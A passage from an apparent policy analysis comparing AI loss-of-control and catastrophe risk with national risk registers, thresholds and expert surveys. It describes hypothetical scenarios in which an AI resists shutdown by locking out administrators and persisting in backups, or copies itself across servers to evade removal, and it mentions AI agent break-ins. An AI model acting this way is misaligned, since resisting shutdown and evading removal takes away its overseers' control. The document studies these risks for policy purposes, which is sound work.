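The newer evidence weakens the 30-year judgement on human disempowerment but does not overturn it. The chapter treated such scenarios as thought exercises without empirical support. The break-ins by AI agents in the summer of 2026 are some evidence for an early step in such a scenario. There is still no evidence of a system that people could not stop, and the incidents do not show how loss of control would become a global catastrophe, which is the question the researchers raised.

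The judgement was also less firm than it sounds. Finding no compelling evidence that disempowerment could happen is weaker than finding evidence that it could not, and 30 years is a long time for a technology whose rate of progress the same chapter treats as an open question. A government could reasonably cite the study as showing that the case for disempowerment was weak in 2024, but not as showing that the country was safe until 2054.

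### The intelligence agencies' assessment of 2026

The US intelligence agencies published a newer official view of AI in their March 2026 Annual Threat Assessment, which covers the most serious threats to American national security over the coming year. The assessment has three broad sections, on the homeland, technological challenges and "diverse threat vectors" (Wang, 2026, *ODNI Releases 2026 Threat Assessment*). AI is in the technology section with quantum computing.

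The agencies are largely concerned with what rivals could do with AI. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) calls AI a major subtheme of the assessment and points to its use in combat and its effect on economic competitiveness. The assessment leaves out AI's role in disinformation, which British and Dutch government analysts both include. Kozlowskyj (2026), in *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment*, reads the assessment as a shift towards treating AI, quantum computing and advanced computer chips as the main components of national power, with China as the most prominent competitor.

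The Defense Post's headline, *AI Tops National Security Threat List in 2026 US Intel Report*, makes this sound like a ranking, but AI's prominent place in the technology section does not show that the agencies consider it more dangerous than nuclear war, or that they compared the two on a common scale. The placement also can't be used to update the 2024 study, because whether AI could decide a contest with China is a separate question from whether it could threaten civilisation, and either could happen without the other.

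### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

A report from the Federation of American Scientists offers a more systematic way to describe AI's effect on other dangers. It came out of workshops on biosecurity, cyber security, nuclear risk and military uses of AI, which more than 300 people attended. The Future of Life Institute, which called in 2023 for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems, funded the project. The views in the report are those of its authors.

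The report uses a formula that is familiar in national security:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Threat covers the people or groups who could cause harm, their intentions and their capabilities. Vulnerability means the weaknesses that let them succeed, whether in a computer, an institution or a team of people and machines. Consequence is the harm that follows. British assessors already use much the same factors for attacks, and the federation applies them to AI.

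AI may increase all three factors at once by giving attackers new abilities, adding opaque systems that hide weaknesses, and leaving defenders less time to respond. Because the factors multiply, if AI raised each by 20%, the overall risk would rise by 73% (1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.73). An assessor who considered only what AI did for attackers would find a 20% increase.

An assessor could also use the formula to avoid double counting, by estimating the risk of a pandemic with and without AI, keeping the full figure in the pandemic entry, and publishing the difference beside it as AI's contribution. AI would need a separate entry only for harm that no other entry covered. This would avoid counting the same deaths twice, though it would not settle how to divide a catastrophe among several necessary causes. The estimates would be hard to make, because Willis and colleagues found the evidence too thin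 to estimate one probability, and this method requires estimates of three factors, each with and without AI.

The formula works less well if AI itself becomes the danger. The federation acknowledges that the line between threat and vulnerability may then blur, because weak oversight of a powerful system could lead to a loss of control that makes the system itself a threat. The same weakness would appear in two factors, so halving it would appear to cut the risk to a quarter, although the true risk might fall only by half. Before using the formula, an assessor would therefore have to decide whether the actor was a person, a person working with AI, or the AI system itself. The federation tells policymakers to ask this question first about any proposal.

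## Measuring loss of control against a US threshold for national emergencies

The death scale in the American study of global catastrophes is too coarse to show how serious a smaller AI failure would be. The US government assesses emergencies of that size separately in the Strategic National Risk Assessment (SNRA), which sets a minimum level of harm for many of the events it covers. In November 2025 Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, used one of these minimums to separate ordinary AI failures from loss of control.

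### What makes an emergency national

A presidential directive told the US government to prepare for the threats that posed the greatest risk to the country's security. Officials had to compare those threats before deciding which capabilities to build. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) led the comparison in 2011, with support from the intelligence agencies and the Attorney General's office. The *Strategic National Risk Assessment Unclassified Documentation of Findings* calls the result the country's first national risk assessment and lists comparing attacks with natural disasters and accidents as one of its central goals.

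Most of the results are classified, but DHS's *The Strategic National Risk Assessment in Support of PPD 8* (2011) explains the method. It lists 23 events: nine natural hazards, four accidents and ten kinds of attack. Each has a distinct beginning and end, which rules out chronic problems. Officials also set a threshold for many of the events.

| Event | Harm needed to count as national (2011) |
|---|---|
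| Earthquake, flood, hurricane or wildfire | Over $100 million in direct losses |
| Cyber attack on data | $1 billion in losses |
| Cyber attack with physical effects | One death or $100 million in losses |
| Dam failure | One death |
| Accidental food contamination | 100 people in hospital and a response by several states |
| Armed assault by terrorists | One death or injury |
| Nuclear, chemical or biological terrorism | No minimum |

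Some events have no minimum because their shock could make them national emergencies even if they killed few people. Officials did not put a dollar value on deaths, so the table does not imply that one death is as bad as losing $100 million. They also reported six kinds of harm separately (deaths, injuries and illness, direct economic costs, displacement of people, psychological distress and environmental damage) because they thought combining them was infeasible, although British assessors combine theirs into one score.

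The 2015 update, *Strategic National Risk Assessment 2015 Summary of Findings* (2015), adds droughts and winter storms, with a threshold of $1 billion each, and sets the same threshold for space weather. Several droughts and winter storms cause hundreds of millions of dollars of damage every year, so a $100 million threshold would have included ordinary bad weather. Officials also dropped the dollar threshold for cyber attacks and moved them to a list of dangers that they described in words and did not compare with others. The department separately commissioned RAND (2018) to compare natural and man-made threats.

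The thresholds also affect how common an event appears, because the SNRA estimates how many times a year each event reaches its threshold. For floods, the best estimate was four times a year, with a range from once every two years to ten times a year. A national-level event can therefore be fairly routine, and a higher threshold would make floods look rarer even if actual flooding stayed the same.

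### Three degrees of loss of control

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) begins with a disagreement over how to define loss of control. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes it as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Read literally, this definition could cover a system that cheats on a test. The International AI Safety Report's definition requires that there be no clear path to regaining control, which excludes nearly every incident so far. A government could raise the alarm over trivial faults if it used the first definition, or miss early warnings if it used the second.

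The researchers propose three degrees:

- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is relatively easy to contain.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult to contain, but people can do it, perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, as human extinction would be.

The paper counts only bounded and strict events as loss of control. It separates deviation from bounded loss of control using the highest economic threshold in the 2011 Strategic National Risk Assessment (SNRA), which is $1 billion for a cyber attack on data, or about $1.4 billion after adjusting for inflation. The line between bounded and strict loss of control is an existential catastrophe, which would destroy humanity's long-term potential. The paper found no agreed figure for such a catastrophe, so the position of that line on its graph is only illustrative.

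### How the researchers chose and plotted 12 scenarios

Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works from universities, think tanks and governments to see what other researchers mean by loss of control. They looked for passages that explained in detail how an AI system could cause a particular outcome, and kept the 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four published definitions. They then dropped scenarios whose outcomes were too vague to estimate their economic cost, which left 12.

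| Scenario | Estimated cost | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction (four scenarios) | $543.5 trillion each | Average of the world's total wealth and a published estimate based on the value of lives |
| AI releases a lethal virus | $120 trillion | 25–35% of people die, valued at $50,000 each |
| People must shut down an AI-run production network | $16.7 trillion | Fall in world output in the Great Depression |
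| AI helps terrorists to release biological weapons | $14.4 trillion | Cost of Covid-19 |
| A security system locks administrators out of critical services | $13.3 trillion | Two hurricanes, scaled up to the whole United States |
| Military AI misreads Chinese manoeuvres and conflict spreads | $5.5 trillion | Estimates for a conflict over Taiwan |
| AI causes blackouts while managing power grids | $2.26 trillion | 5–15% of US and EU demand unmet for three months |
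| An email assistant makes people anxious and distrustful | $6.32 billion a year | Medical costs of more anxiety disorders in the US |
| AI hacks financial systems | $3 billion | "Billions of dollars" stolen in the original story |

The graph's two axes are severity and persistence. Severity means how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence means how hard it is to interrupt the harm, including how hard it is to stop the AI system from doing more. The researchers use cost to measure both, reasoning that worse disasters cost more, as do longer blackouts, heatwaves and recessions.

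They convert each cost to a score with a logarithmic formula:

score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

A cost of $1 scores 0 and $550 trillion scores 100, with each tenfold increase in cost adding about seven points. The $1.4 billion threshold scores 62, the $3 billion hack scores 64, and the $120 trillion pandemic scores 96.

Because each scenario has the same cost on both axes, all 12 points lie on a diagonal line, and the second axis adds no information. Stix and colleagues say they had too little detail to estimate persistence separately. They also acknowledge that cost is an imperfect measure, that the boundaries are inexact, and that extinction may be over-represented because it is unusually easy to price. If a scenario had no stated location, they assumed it took place in the United States.

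Eight of the 12 scenarios are bounded and four are strict. None falls below $1.4 billion, so the researchers infer that people who write about loss of control mean something larger than the AI failures seen so far. That is a reasonable description of the literature, but it is weak evidence for where the threshold should be, because people who write about dangerous AI have little reason to describe minor accidents. The 12 scenarios also come from only eight works, two of which supply half of them. Any threshold below $3 billion would have sorted the scenarios in the same way, so the only basis for the $1.4 billion figure is the SNRA.

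The list also has no scenario costing between $6.32 billion and $2.26 trillion, so it gives emergency planners no example of an AI disaster on the scale of a major hurricane. Hurricane Maria, one of the hurricanes used in the estimates, cost $90 billion.

### What a software failure must cost

The global IT outage of July 2024 shows what the threshold means in practice. The British government modelled its entry for "digital resilience failure" on this outage, which did not involve an attack. A faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed Windows computers and disrupted airlines, banks and healthcare, according to Reuters' *Fortune 500 firms to see $5.4 billion in CrowdStrike losses* (2024).

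The $5.4 billion estimate comes from Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) and covers direct losses at Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft. The Fortune 500 are the largest American companies by revenue. The estimate is nearly four times the adjusted threshold, so the outage qualifies on cost.

| Loss | Estimate | Share of $1.4 billion |
|---|---|---|
| All Fortune 500 companies except Microsoft | $5.4 billion | 386% |
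| Healthcare companies | $1.94 billion | 138% |
| Banks | $1.15 billion | 82% |
| Six airlines | $860 million | 61% |

Losses in healthcare alone would have been enough to meet the threshold. Parametrix estimated an average loss of about $44 million for each affected company, so a failure that hit 32 such companies would just reach it. A failure at a single company would usually fall well short. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights and estimated that it might owe customers $380 million, about 27% of the threshold, according to ABC News' *CrowdStrike estimates the tech meltdown caused by its bungling*.

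Parametrix sells insurance against this kind of disruption, and it published its estimate five days after the outage using its own financial model. But the true loss would have to be about a quarter of the estimate for the outage to fall below the threshold. Parametrix's longer analysis, *CrowdStrike's Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024), explains that the estimate leaves out knock-on effects on other businesses, so the overall loss was probably higher.

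Which losses an official counts matters more than how precisely they are estimated. Parametrix expected insurance to cover only $540 million to $1.08 billion, and Gorelick (2024) reported that other insurance analysts also expected most of the damage to be uninsured. An official who relied on insurance claims would therefore place the same outage below the threshold.

The outage would not have had an entry in the SNRA even if it had cost enough to meet the threshold. The $1 billion threshold applied to attacks, and none of the four accidents on the 2011 list was a software failure. An AI malfunction would also lack an entry, much as it falls between malicious and accidental risks in the British register. If the malfunction damaged equipment or killed someone, the closest American comparison would be a cyber attack with physical effects, whose threshold was one death or $100 million. Apollo's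 choice of the highest threshold therefore makes little difference to its 12 scenarios but could make a large difference to a real incident.

### What an AI event would need besides cost

The outage was expensive, but it was not loss of control. No AI system was pursuing an aim its operators had not given it, and nothing in the software prevented repair. Recovery took days, partly because physical computers took longer to restore.

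An AI event would have to meet two more conditions. The AI system would have to act in a way its operators did not intend, because its aims differed from theirs or it malfunctioned. It would also have to be difficult to stop. The scenario with the security system meets both conditions. The AI treats attempts to shut it down as threats, locks out the administrators and survives in backups after people take the main systems offline. They eventually recover, so Stix and colleagues class it as bounded.

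A crime in which AI was used to cause $5 billion of damage would not meet the first condition if the system did what the criminals asked. If an AI agent sent out a faulty update by mistake, the incident might meet the first condition but not the second if engineers could switch the agent off and withdraw the update. The incident would still score 66 for persistence on Apollo's graph, because the graph calculates persistence from cost.

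Events with low severity but high persistence are more worrying than the reverse. Suppose an AI system copied itself onto thousands of servers and people needed six months to remove it, at a cost of $200 million. Judged by cost alone, this would be a deviation, the same class as an AI agent deleting a company's database. But it would show that a system could resist removal for months, and a later system might do far more damage in that time. The researchers list such events as a subject for future work. They may be the most important events to classify correctly for a government looking for early warnings.

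A better test would record the harm done separately from the time and effort needed to regain control. An incident could then count as loss of control before it caused much harm.

### What a money scale leaves out

A common threshold is useful because it stops people from describing every chatbot error as loss of control, and it lets an official compare an AI failure with a flood or a cyber attack without first settling what AI might do in 50 years. Dollar losses are a sensible measure for events that mainly destroy property or interrupt business.

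Deaths fit the scale much less well. Some of Apollo's estimates value a life at $50,000, so an event would need to kill 28,000 people before the deaths alone reached $1.4 billion, whereas the SNRA counts a dam failure that kills one person. At $10 million per life, 140 deaths would be enough. The SNRA avoided this problem by never converting deaths into dollars, but Apollo reintroduces it by applying the SNRA's economic threshold to every kind of harm.

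The bounded category's upper limit is nearly 400,000 times its lower limit, so the category includes both a $3 billion theft and a pandemic that kills at least two billion people.

Extinction scores 100 and the pandemic scores 96. In dollars, extinction is about 4.5 times worse. That ratio mostly reflects the number of people who die and the wealth they leave behind, and gives little weight to the ability of pandemic survivors to rebuild. Stix and colleagues recognise this difference by putting extinction in its own category, but they base the category on their definition of permanence rather than on the dollar estimates.

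Human disempowerment without extinction is even harder to measure, because the economy might keep growing and a measure of economic damage could then show no loss. The study excludes this outcome because it was too uncertain to put a dollar value on. Two of the sources for the study's extinction estimates discuss disempowerment, but the study could include them only by assuming that disempowerment ended in extinction.

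Gradual loss of control would fail the SNRA's entry test because it has no distinct beginning. For example, the cost of the email assistant scenario in Apollo's list passes the threshold, but people in the scenario take years to notice the harm. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) treats sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks. It describes each risk by seven features, such as whether anyone intends the harm, whether it involves one AI system or several, and whether it develops through feedback loops. These features help officials choose preventive measures, which a dollar figure can't do, but they don't show which risk is larger.

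### A threshold without a frequency

Officials set the SNRA's minimum levels of harm so that they could then estimate how often events would exceed them. Stix and colleagues state clearly that they provide no likelihood for any of their scenarios. Their graph can show that an AI-caused blackout would be worse than a $100 million flood, but it cannot rank the two as risks without their likelihoods. Such floods happen about four times a year, and nobody knows whether the blackout will ever happen.

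The researchers do make a broader argument about likelihood. They expect society to reach a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have enough capability, access and authority to cause loss of control if something goes wrong. Even if developers gave AI the right aims, systems could still malfunction in unforeseen ways. Since nobody can guarantee that this will never happen, the researchers call every deployment "a roll of the dice" and conclude that loss of control would eventually follow unless safeguards kept preventing it.

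This argument is a good reason to have safeguards, but an assessor can't use it to place AI on a risk matrix. A constant annual chance of 0.1% and one of 10% would both make the event almost certain eventually, but the chance over five years would be 0.5% in the first case and 41% in the second. The argument also assumes that the annual chance doesn't shrink too quickly. If it began at 1% and halved every year as safeguards improved, the total chance would never reach 2%.

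American officials faced a similar lack of data on cyber attacks in 2011. According to a project draft, *Strategic National Risk Assessment* (2015), specialists from several intelligence agencies estimated how often an attack on data would reach the national threshold over the next five years. The estimates were the group's opinion, and none of the agencies had formally checked them. Experts could estimate the frequency of bounded loss of control in the same way, but they would need a more precise definition of the event than anything between a $1.4 billion failure and the near-destruction of humanity.

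## Expert and public rankings of AI risk

In late 2025, researchers from MIT and the University of Queensland ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions in several rounds and may revise their answers after seeing the group's. They asked AI specialists for the kind of estimates that American intelligence specialists had made for cyber attacks in 2011. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports that the panel put the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities within five years at 21.5%. A catastrophic risk with that likelihood would fall in the same cell as a pandemic on the British risk matrix.

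The panel rated only AI risks. In surveys that compare AI with other dangers, AI's rank depends heavily on the question asked. Respondents to the World Economic Forum's 2026 survey ranked AI 30th of 33 risks over the next two years and fifth over the next ten.

### Who answered and what they rated

The panel had 272 members from 37 countries. Each had at least two years' experience in a relevant job or had made at least three substantial research contributions on AI risk and governance. About 45% worked at universities, 24% at other research organisations, 5% in government and 4% at the companies that develop the most capable AI. Nearly 80% came from Europe or North America.

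The researchers invited some experts directly, asked them to nominate colleagues, approached others through professional networks and let people volunteer through a public form. They could measure the response rate only for the first two routes, where 163 of the 826 people invited (20%) took part. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who worry a lot about AI are probably more likely to volunteer for such a survey. Of the 272 members, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran from September to November 2025. Between rounds, members saw charts of the group's ratings and one another's anonymous comments.

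The study covers 24 risk domains from MIT's AI Risk Repository, which sorts 1,725 documented risks from 74 earlier frameworks. The domains form seven groups:

- discrimination and toxic content
- privacy and security
- misinformation
- malicious use
- how people interact with AI, such as relying on it too much
- social, economic and environmental harm
- failures and limitations of the AI systems themselves

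Members rated only the domains in which they claimed expertise, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each domain, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible harm on a similar scale, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide.

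They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations add no new measures specific to AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The researchers deliberately kept the second description short, so members may have imagined quite different policies.

### The estimates for 2030

The table shows the five domains with the highest average severity, plus the one closest to loss of control (AI pursuing its own goals).

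| Domain | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyber attacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | About 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | 5–10% |

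The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals for the panel's average. They indicate only how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, not the full uncertainty about the risk.

Under business as usual, the panel gave 18 of the 24 domains at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. With mitigations, all 24 stayed above 5%, and five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyber attacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and concentration of power.

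These figures can't be added because the domains overlap. "Weapons and cyber attacks" covers people who deliberately use AI to do harm. "Dangerous capabilities" covers what the systems can do, including deception and weapons design, whether the harm comes from misuse, an accident or the system's own aims. An AI system that helped somebody make a biological weapon could belong in both. If 18 domains each had an independent 10% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 85%. If all the catastrophes were the same few events, the total could be as low as 21.5%. The researchers did not ask for a total, and they warn readers not to infer one.

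The averages also obscure disagreement within the panel. Some members thought a catastrophe from AI pursuing its own goals was unlikely but possible, and potentially very fast, while others found this implausible for current kinds of AI. An average can look like a moderate view that hardly anyone holds. If eight out of ten experts said 5% and two said 85%, the average would be 21%. Saeri and colleagues did not test the severity ratings for consensus, and they report that members disagreed most about how likely the extreme outcomes were.

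The panel's list of the five most severe domains is a poor guide for a register of emergencies. It ranks domains by their average score on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), which treats the step from severe to catastrophic as no bigger than the step from negligible to minor. A domain that was certain to cause severe harm would score 4, while one with an even chance of minor or catastrophic harm would score only 3.5. This may be why the top five includes false information but not AI pursuing its own goals, which the panel thought was more likely to end in catastrophe.

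The researchers also let every member choose up to three main concerns from the full list. The most common choice was weapons and cyber attacks, at only 26.8%, followed by concentration of power at 23.5% and large-scale disinformation and surveillance at 22.1%. A government that wanted to add a single AI scenario to its register would have no obvious choice from these results.

### AI in the pandemic's cell

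The British register's fourth likelihood band covers chances of 5–25%, which includes the 21.5% estimate for dangerous capabilities. If its impact were scored as catastrophic, the risk would share a cell of the risk matrix with a pandemic and the failure of water infrastructure. Mitigations that cut the chance to 12% would nearly halve the risk but leave it in the same cell.

Weapons and cyber attacks are malicious, so British officials would assess them over two years. If the annual chance stayed constant, 21% over five years would be 9% over two, which is in the same band. With mitigations, the estimate would fall from 12% over five years to almost exactly 5% over two, on the border with the band below.

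This placement seems less significant because the same steps would put all 24 domains in the pandemic's cell. Their estimates all lie between 5% and 21.5%. The domains include exposure to toxic content and AI that works less accurately for some groups of people. These can do serious harm, but one panel member who assessed toxic content wrote that catastrophic outcomes from it alone "remain unlikely" within five years. A register that listed all 24 beside a pandemic would be of little use to an emergency planner.

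The panel's ratings are also hard to compare with the British register because the panel considered harm to the whole world, while the register covers harm to the United Kingdom. The country has a little under 1% of the world's people, so its proportionate share of a million deaths would be more than 8,000, enough for the top fatality score. It has about 3% of the world economy, so its share of a $100 billion loss would be about $3 billion, well below the tens of billions of pounds needed for the top economic score. An official would need to know which kind of catastrophe the experts had in mind, but can't tell from the study's percentages because the study combined ten areas of harm into one rating.

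Even if the panel were badly wrong, AI would belong somewhere on the matrix. If only one in ten of the catastrophes it expected had a catastrophic impact on Britain, the chance of such an impact from dangerous capabilities would fall to about 2%, in the third band. If it were one in a hundred, the chance would be about 0.2%, at the bottom of the second band. The register already includes catastrophic risks that are much less likely than a pandemic, such as a national power cut. The panel's figures are therefore better evidence for giving AI an entry than for ranking it level with a pandemic.

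### What the panel counted as a catastrophe

The financial threshold probably raised some of the estimates. An early version of the survey set the threshold for a catastrophe at $10 billion. The researchers increased it to $100 billion after a trial with six experts, partly because some of the risks already cost more than $10 billion a year.

That did not fully solve the problem. Some members divided the $100 billion evenly over the five-year period and argued that fraud or cyber attacks using AI had already passed the resulting threshold of $20 billion a year. Another member pointed out that a million software engineers earning $100,000 each would lose $100 billion between them if they were out of work for a year. That would count as a catastrophe even if AI made society better off overall.

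These are reasonable readings of the question, but they describe a different kind of harm from a pandemic. Five years of fraud can cost as much as a disaster without requiring an emergency response. Under the British system, most of it would be a chronic risk.

The most important limitation is the lack of a comparison. Nobody asked a panel of hurricane specialists to use the same scale. If they added up losses over five years, they would probably also report a very high chance of catastrophe, since Hurricane Maria alone cost $90 billion. Without their answers, it is unclear whether 21.5% is alarmingly high or fairly ordinary for a worldwide danger.

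Intangible harm can distort the comparison in the other direction. The scale puts a permanent authoritarian takeover in the same class as a million deaths, although Saeri and colleagues suggest it might be closer to 100 million deaths. British and Dutch assessors also score damage to security and political life, so leaving such harm out would not make the study more like a national assessment. But these assessors score each kind of harm separately before combining the results, so other officials can see which harms led to a high rating.

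The researchers argue that many systems for managing risk would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable" and require action. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, an online summary of the study, lists this claim first among the implications. The paper supports the claim with guidelines from two American agencies responsible for dams. Dam engineers can base much of an estimate on flood records and inspections of the structure, whereas the paper describes its own percentages as summaries of what experts believe, not calibrated frequencies. A government would therefore need to decide how far to trust the 10% estimate before judging whether the risk was intolerable.

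### Specialists and superforecasters

Specialists rate most of the risks in national registers, so it would be unfair to dismiss the panel just because AI specialists rated AI. Unlike the panel, though, the registers also rely on officials to compare those ratings with the ratings for other dangers.

Saeri and colleagues chose specialists because generalists would struggle to tell 24 technical domains apart. They accept that this choice has a drawback, since specialists in research on long-range forecasts have often given extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events) have.

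The best-known example is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which specialists rated the danger from AI higher than superforecasters did. The Delphi paper cites a single figure from the tournament, roughly 3% for human extinction caused by AI this century, which doesn't show how far apart the two groups were. Specialists also gave the higher figure in the nuclear forecasts cited in the American study of global risks, so the disagreement is not limited to AI.

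Tournament forecasts also differ sharply from the Delphi panel's estimates, but both could be right because the tournament counted only much larger disasters. According to Saeri and colleagues, the tournament forecasts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%, which would fall in the lowest two British bands. A catastrophe in the tournament meant about 800 million deaths, 800 times the panel's threshold, and larger disasters should be rarer. If an event ten times as deadly were a tenth as likely, a 21.5% chance of a million deaths would imply a 0.03% chance of 800 million, which is within the tournament range. That rule is only an assumption, and the panel also counted financial and intangible harm.

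The researchers found their results "broadly consistent" with estimates from forecasting websites, to within a factor of ten. This only weakly supports a position on the matrix, because a factor of ten spans nearly one and a half British likelihood bands. The Metaculus question they cite also uses different thresholds (1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses).

Progress in AI since 2022 partly tests who was right. Forecasters who expected slow progress now have a reason to give more weight to specialists who expected fast progress. But the specialists' record on progress doesn't show that they can also predict harm. The chance that AI causes a catastrophe by 2030 depends on both the chance that it becomes capable enough to cause one and the chance that it then does. The figures below are invented.

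| | AI is capable enough by 2030 | Catastrophe if it is | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster, before correction | 10% | 3% | 0.3% |
| Forecaster, after correction | 80% | 3% | 2.4% |
| Specialist | 80% | 25% | 20% |

The correction raises the forecaster's estimate eightfold and moves it up one British band, but the specialist's estimate is still about eight times higher. The remaining gap comes from their disagreement about whether safeguards would work, whether people would misuse the technology and whether society could recover in time. Correct predictions of AI test results provide little evidence about any of these questions.

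This also limits how much a superforecaster's general record can show about AI risk. Accurate predictions of elections and wars show good judgement under uncertainty, which is useful when specialists are likely to be unusually worried. But nobody has a record of predicting AI catastrophes, so a government would do better to publish estimates from both superforecasters and specialists than to treat either group as the authority.

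### The World Economic Forum's survey

The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026), published in January, gives the results of a survey that asked experts to compare AI with other dangers. The survey covered 33 risks, including armed conflict, economic downturns and inequality. More than 1,300 experts worldwide took part, according to PreventionWeb's *Global risks report 2026* (2026).

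| Risk | Top risk for 2026 | Severity over two years | Severity over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adverse outcomes of AI | 8th | 30th | 5th |
| Misinformation and disinformation | 5th | 2nd | 4th |
| Cyber insecurity | 9th | 6th | 8th |

AI rises further between the survey's two-year and ten-year lists than any other risk. The British assessment looks five years ahead, which falls between the two, so the survey could support ranking AI either low or high.

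AI's eighth place for 2026 seems to contradict its 30th place over two years, but the two lists use different questions. For 2026, respondents chose the single risk that worried them most, and the World Economic Forum reports that 4% chose AI. The longer lists rank every risk by severity. A small group of very worried people can put AI eighth on the first list and have little effect on the second. (Geoeconomic confrontation, in which states use trade and finance as weapons, came first for 2026 with only 18%.)

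AI's low two-year rank also reflects how the survey divides the risks. Misinformation and cyber insecurity are separate entries, ranked second and sixth. AI contributes to both, and the Delphi panel counted AI-enabled disinformation and cyber attacks as AI risks. Respondents to the Forum's survey could reasonably count that harm under the other entries and give AI a low rating for the rest. The 30th place therefore doesn't show that they expected AI to do little damage by 2028.

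The long-term concern is mostly about gradual change. The Forum's chapter on AI describes a future in which productivity and unemployment rise together, people lose skills and a sense of purpose, and armed forces rely on systems that could escalate a conflict by mistake. In an extreme version, people hand over control of many parts of society to AI. Only the military example closely resembles an acute risk. Respondents may have been thinking of jobs when they gave the ratings that put AI fifth, so the ranking alone is weak support for an emergency plan.

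AI's near-term rank depends on who is surveyed. In a World Economic Forum survey of executives in 116 countries, AI was among the top five national risks in 20 countries and ranked first in three. Societal polarisation was in the top five in only 16, although it ranked third in the Forum's separate expert survey over the same two-year period. The executives' answers may differ because they were thinking about their own countries and noticed AI's effects on their businesses first.

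Concern about technology has also grown over a longer period. According to the World Economic Forum's *Global risks in 2026 and over the past 5 years* (2026), only two technological risks made the Forum's leading lists in 2022. Cyber insecurity ranked seventh over the next two years, and adverse technological advances in general ranked eighth over the next ten. By 2026, three of the ten most severe long-term risks were technological, and AI had its own entry. Part of that change comes from the new categories, so it doesn't directly measure growing fear of AI.

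Ranks also do not show how much the risks differ in severity. The fifth risk could be almost as severe as the fourth or only half as severe. The survey helps officials spot a danger that an assessment has neglected, but they would still have to estimate the likelihood and impact of a particular event before putting it on a risk matrix.

### The British public survey

The British government also surveys the public about risk. The Cabinet Office's *UK Public Survey of Risk Perception, Resilience and Preparedness* (2026), the second such survey, covered a nationally representative sample of more than 10,000 adults. The government published the results on 19 August 2026, with separate tables for the four nations and for local emergency-planning areas in England, and comparisons with the 2025 survey.

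Public concern is poor evidence of how likely an AI catastrophe is, since most people have no special knowledge of the technology. It is better evidence of whether people would recognise a warning or prepare for a disruption. It is also relevant to value judgements, such as how to weigh a loss of freedom against a loss of life. The Delphi researchers had to make that judgement themselves when they wrote their severity scale.

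The Cabinet Office did its fieldwork from 27 February to 11 May 2026, before the summer's break-ins by AI agents and the prime minister's warning in November. The next survey will be the first chance to learn whether those events changed how the public sees risk.

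## The dispute over giving AI risk a probability

The MIT panel and the forecasters in the 2022 tournament disagreed widely about the danger from AI, but they all gave numbers. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, AI researchers at Princeton University, think governments should disregard estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), an essay in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, they argue that nobody can justify such estimates and that they mislead the officials who use them. They don't object to forecasting as research, or to companies using forecasts in their own decisions.

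### Three ways to justify a probability

A forecaster can base a probability on past cases, a theory of how the event would happen, or personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that all three fail for extinction caused by AI.

Insurers estimate a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers, called a reference class. No reference class is perfect, and two reasonable choices of drivers might give estimates 20% apart, which is close enough for insurance. Greece's possible exit from the euro in 2015 was harder to forecast because no country had left before, but a forecaster could still look at failed negotiations or countries that had withdrawn from treaties. For AI risk, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor think these cases don't help with the main unknowns,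 which are whether anyone will build a superintelligent system and whether people would lose control of it.

Theory can make up for missing cases, as it does for asteroids. Nobody has recorded an impact that caused a global catastrophe, but scientists have observed thousands of small ones and can work out how quickly the frequency falls as the size increases. They use physics and data from nuclear weapons tests to estimate the size at which dust would darken the sky long enough to ruin agriculture. AI has no comparable theory, because the unknowns concern technical progress and how people govern it. Some researchers estimate when AI will match people by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a human brain. That assumption is much less certain than the physics of asteroids, and it doesn't help estimate the probability of losing control of AI.

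That leaves judgement. The table shows the tournament's estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100.

| Group | Lowest quarter of answers, up to | Median | Highest quarter of answers, from |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI specialists | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

The 12% and near-zero estimates differ by a factor of at least 100, even though the participants had spent months trying to persuade one another. Narayanan and Kapoor also read the participants' reasons and found speculation about how AI might behave, but no quantitative models of what would follow once powerful AI existed.

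### What a track record can prove

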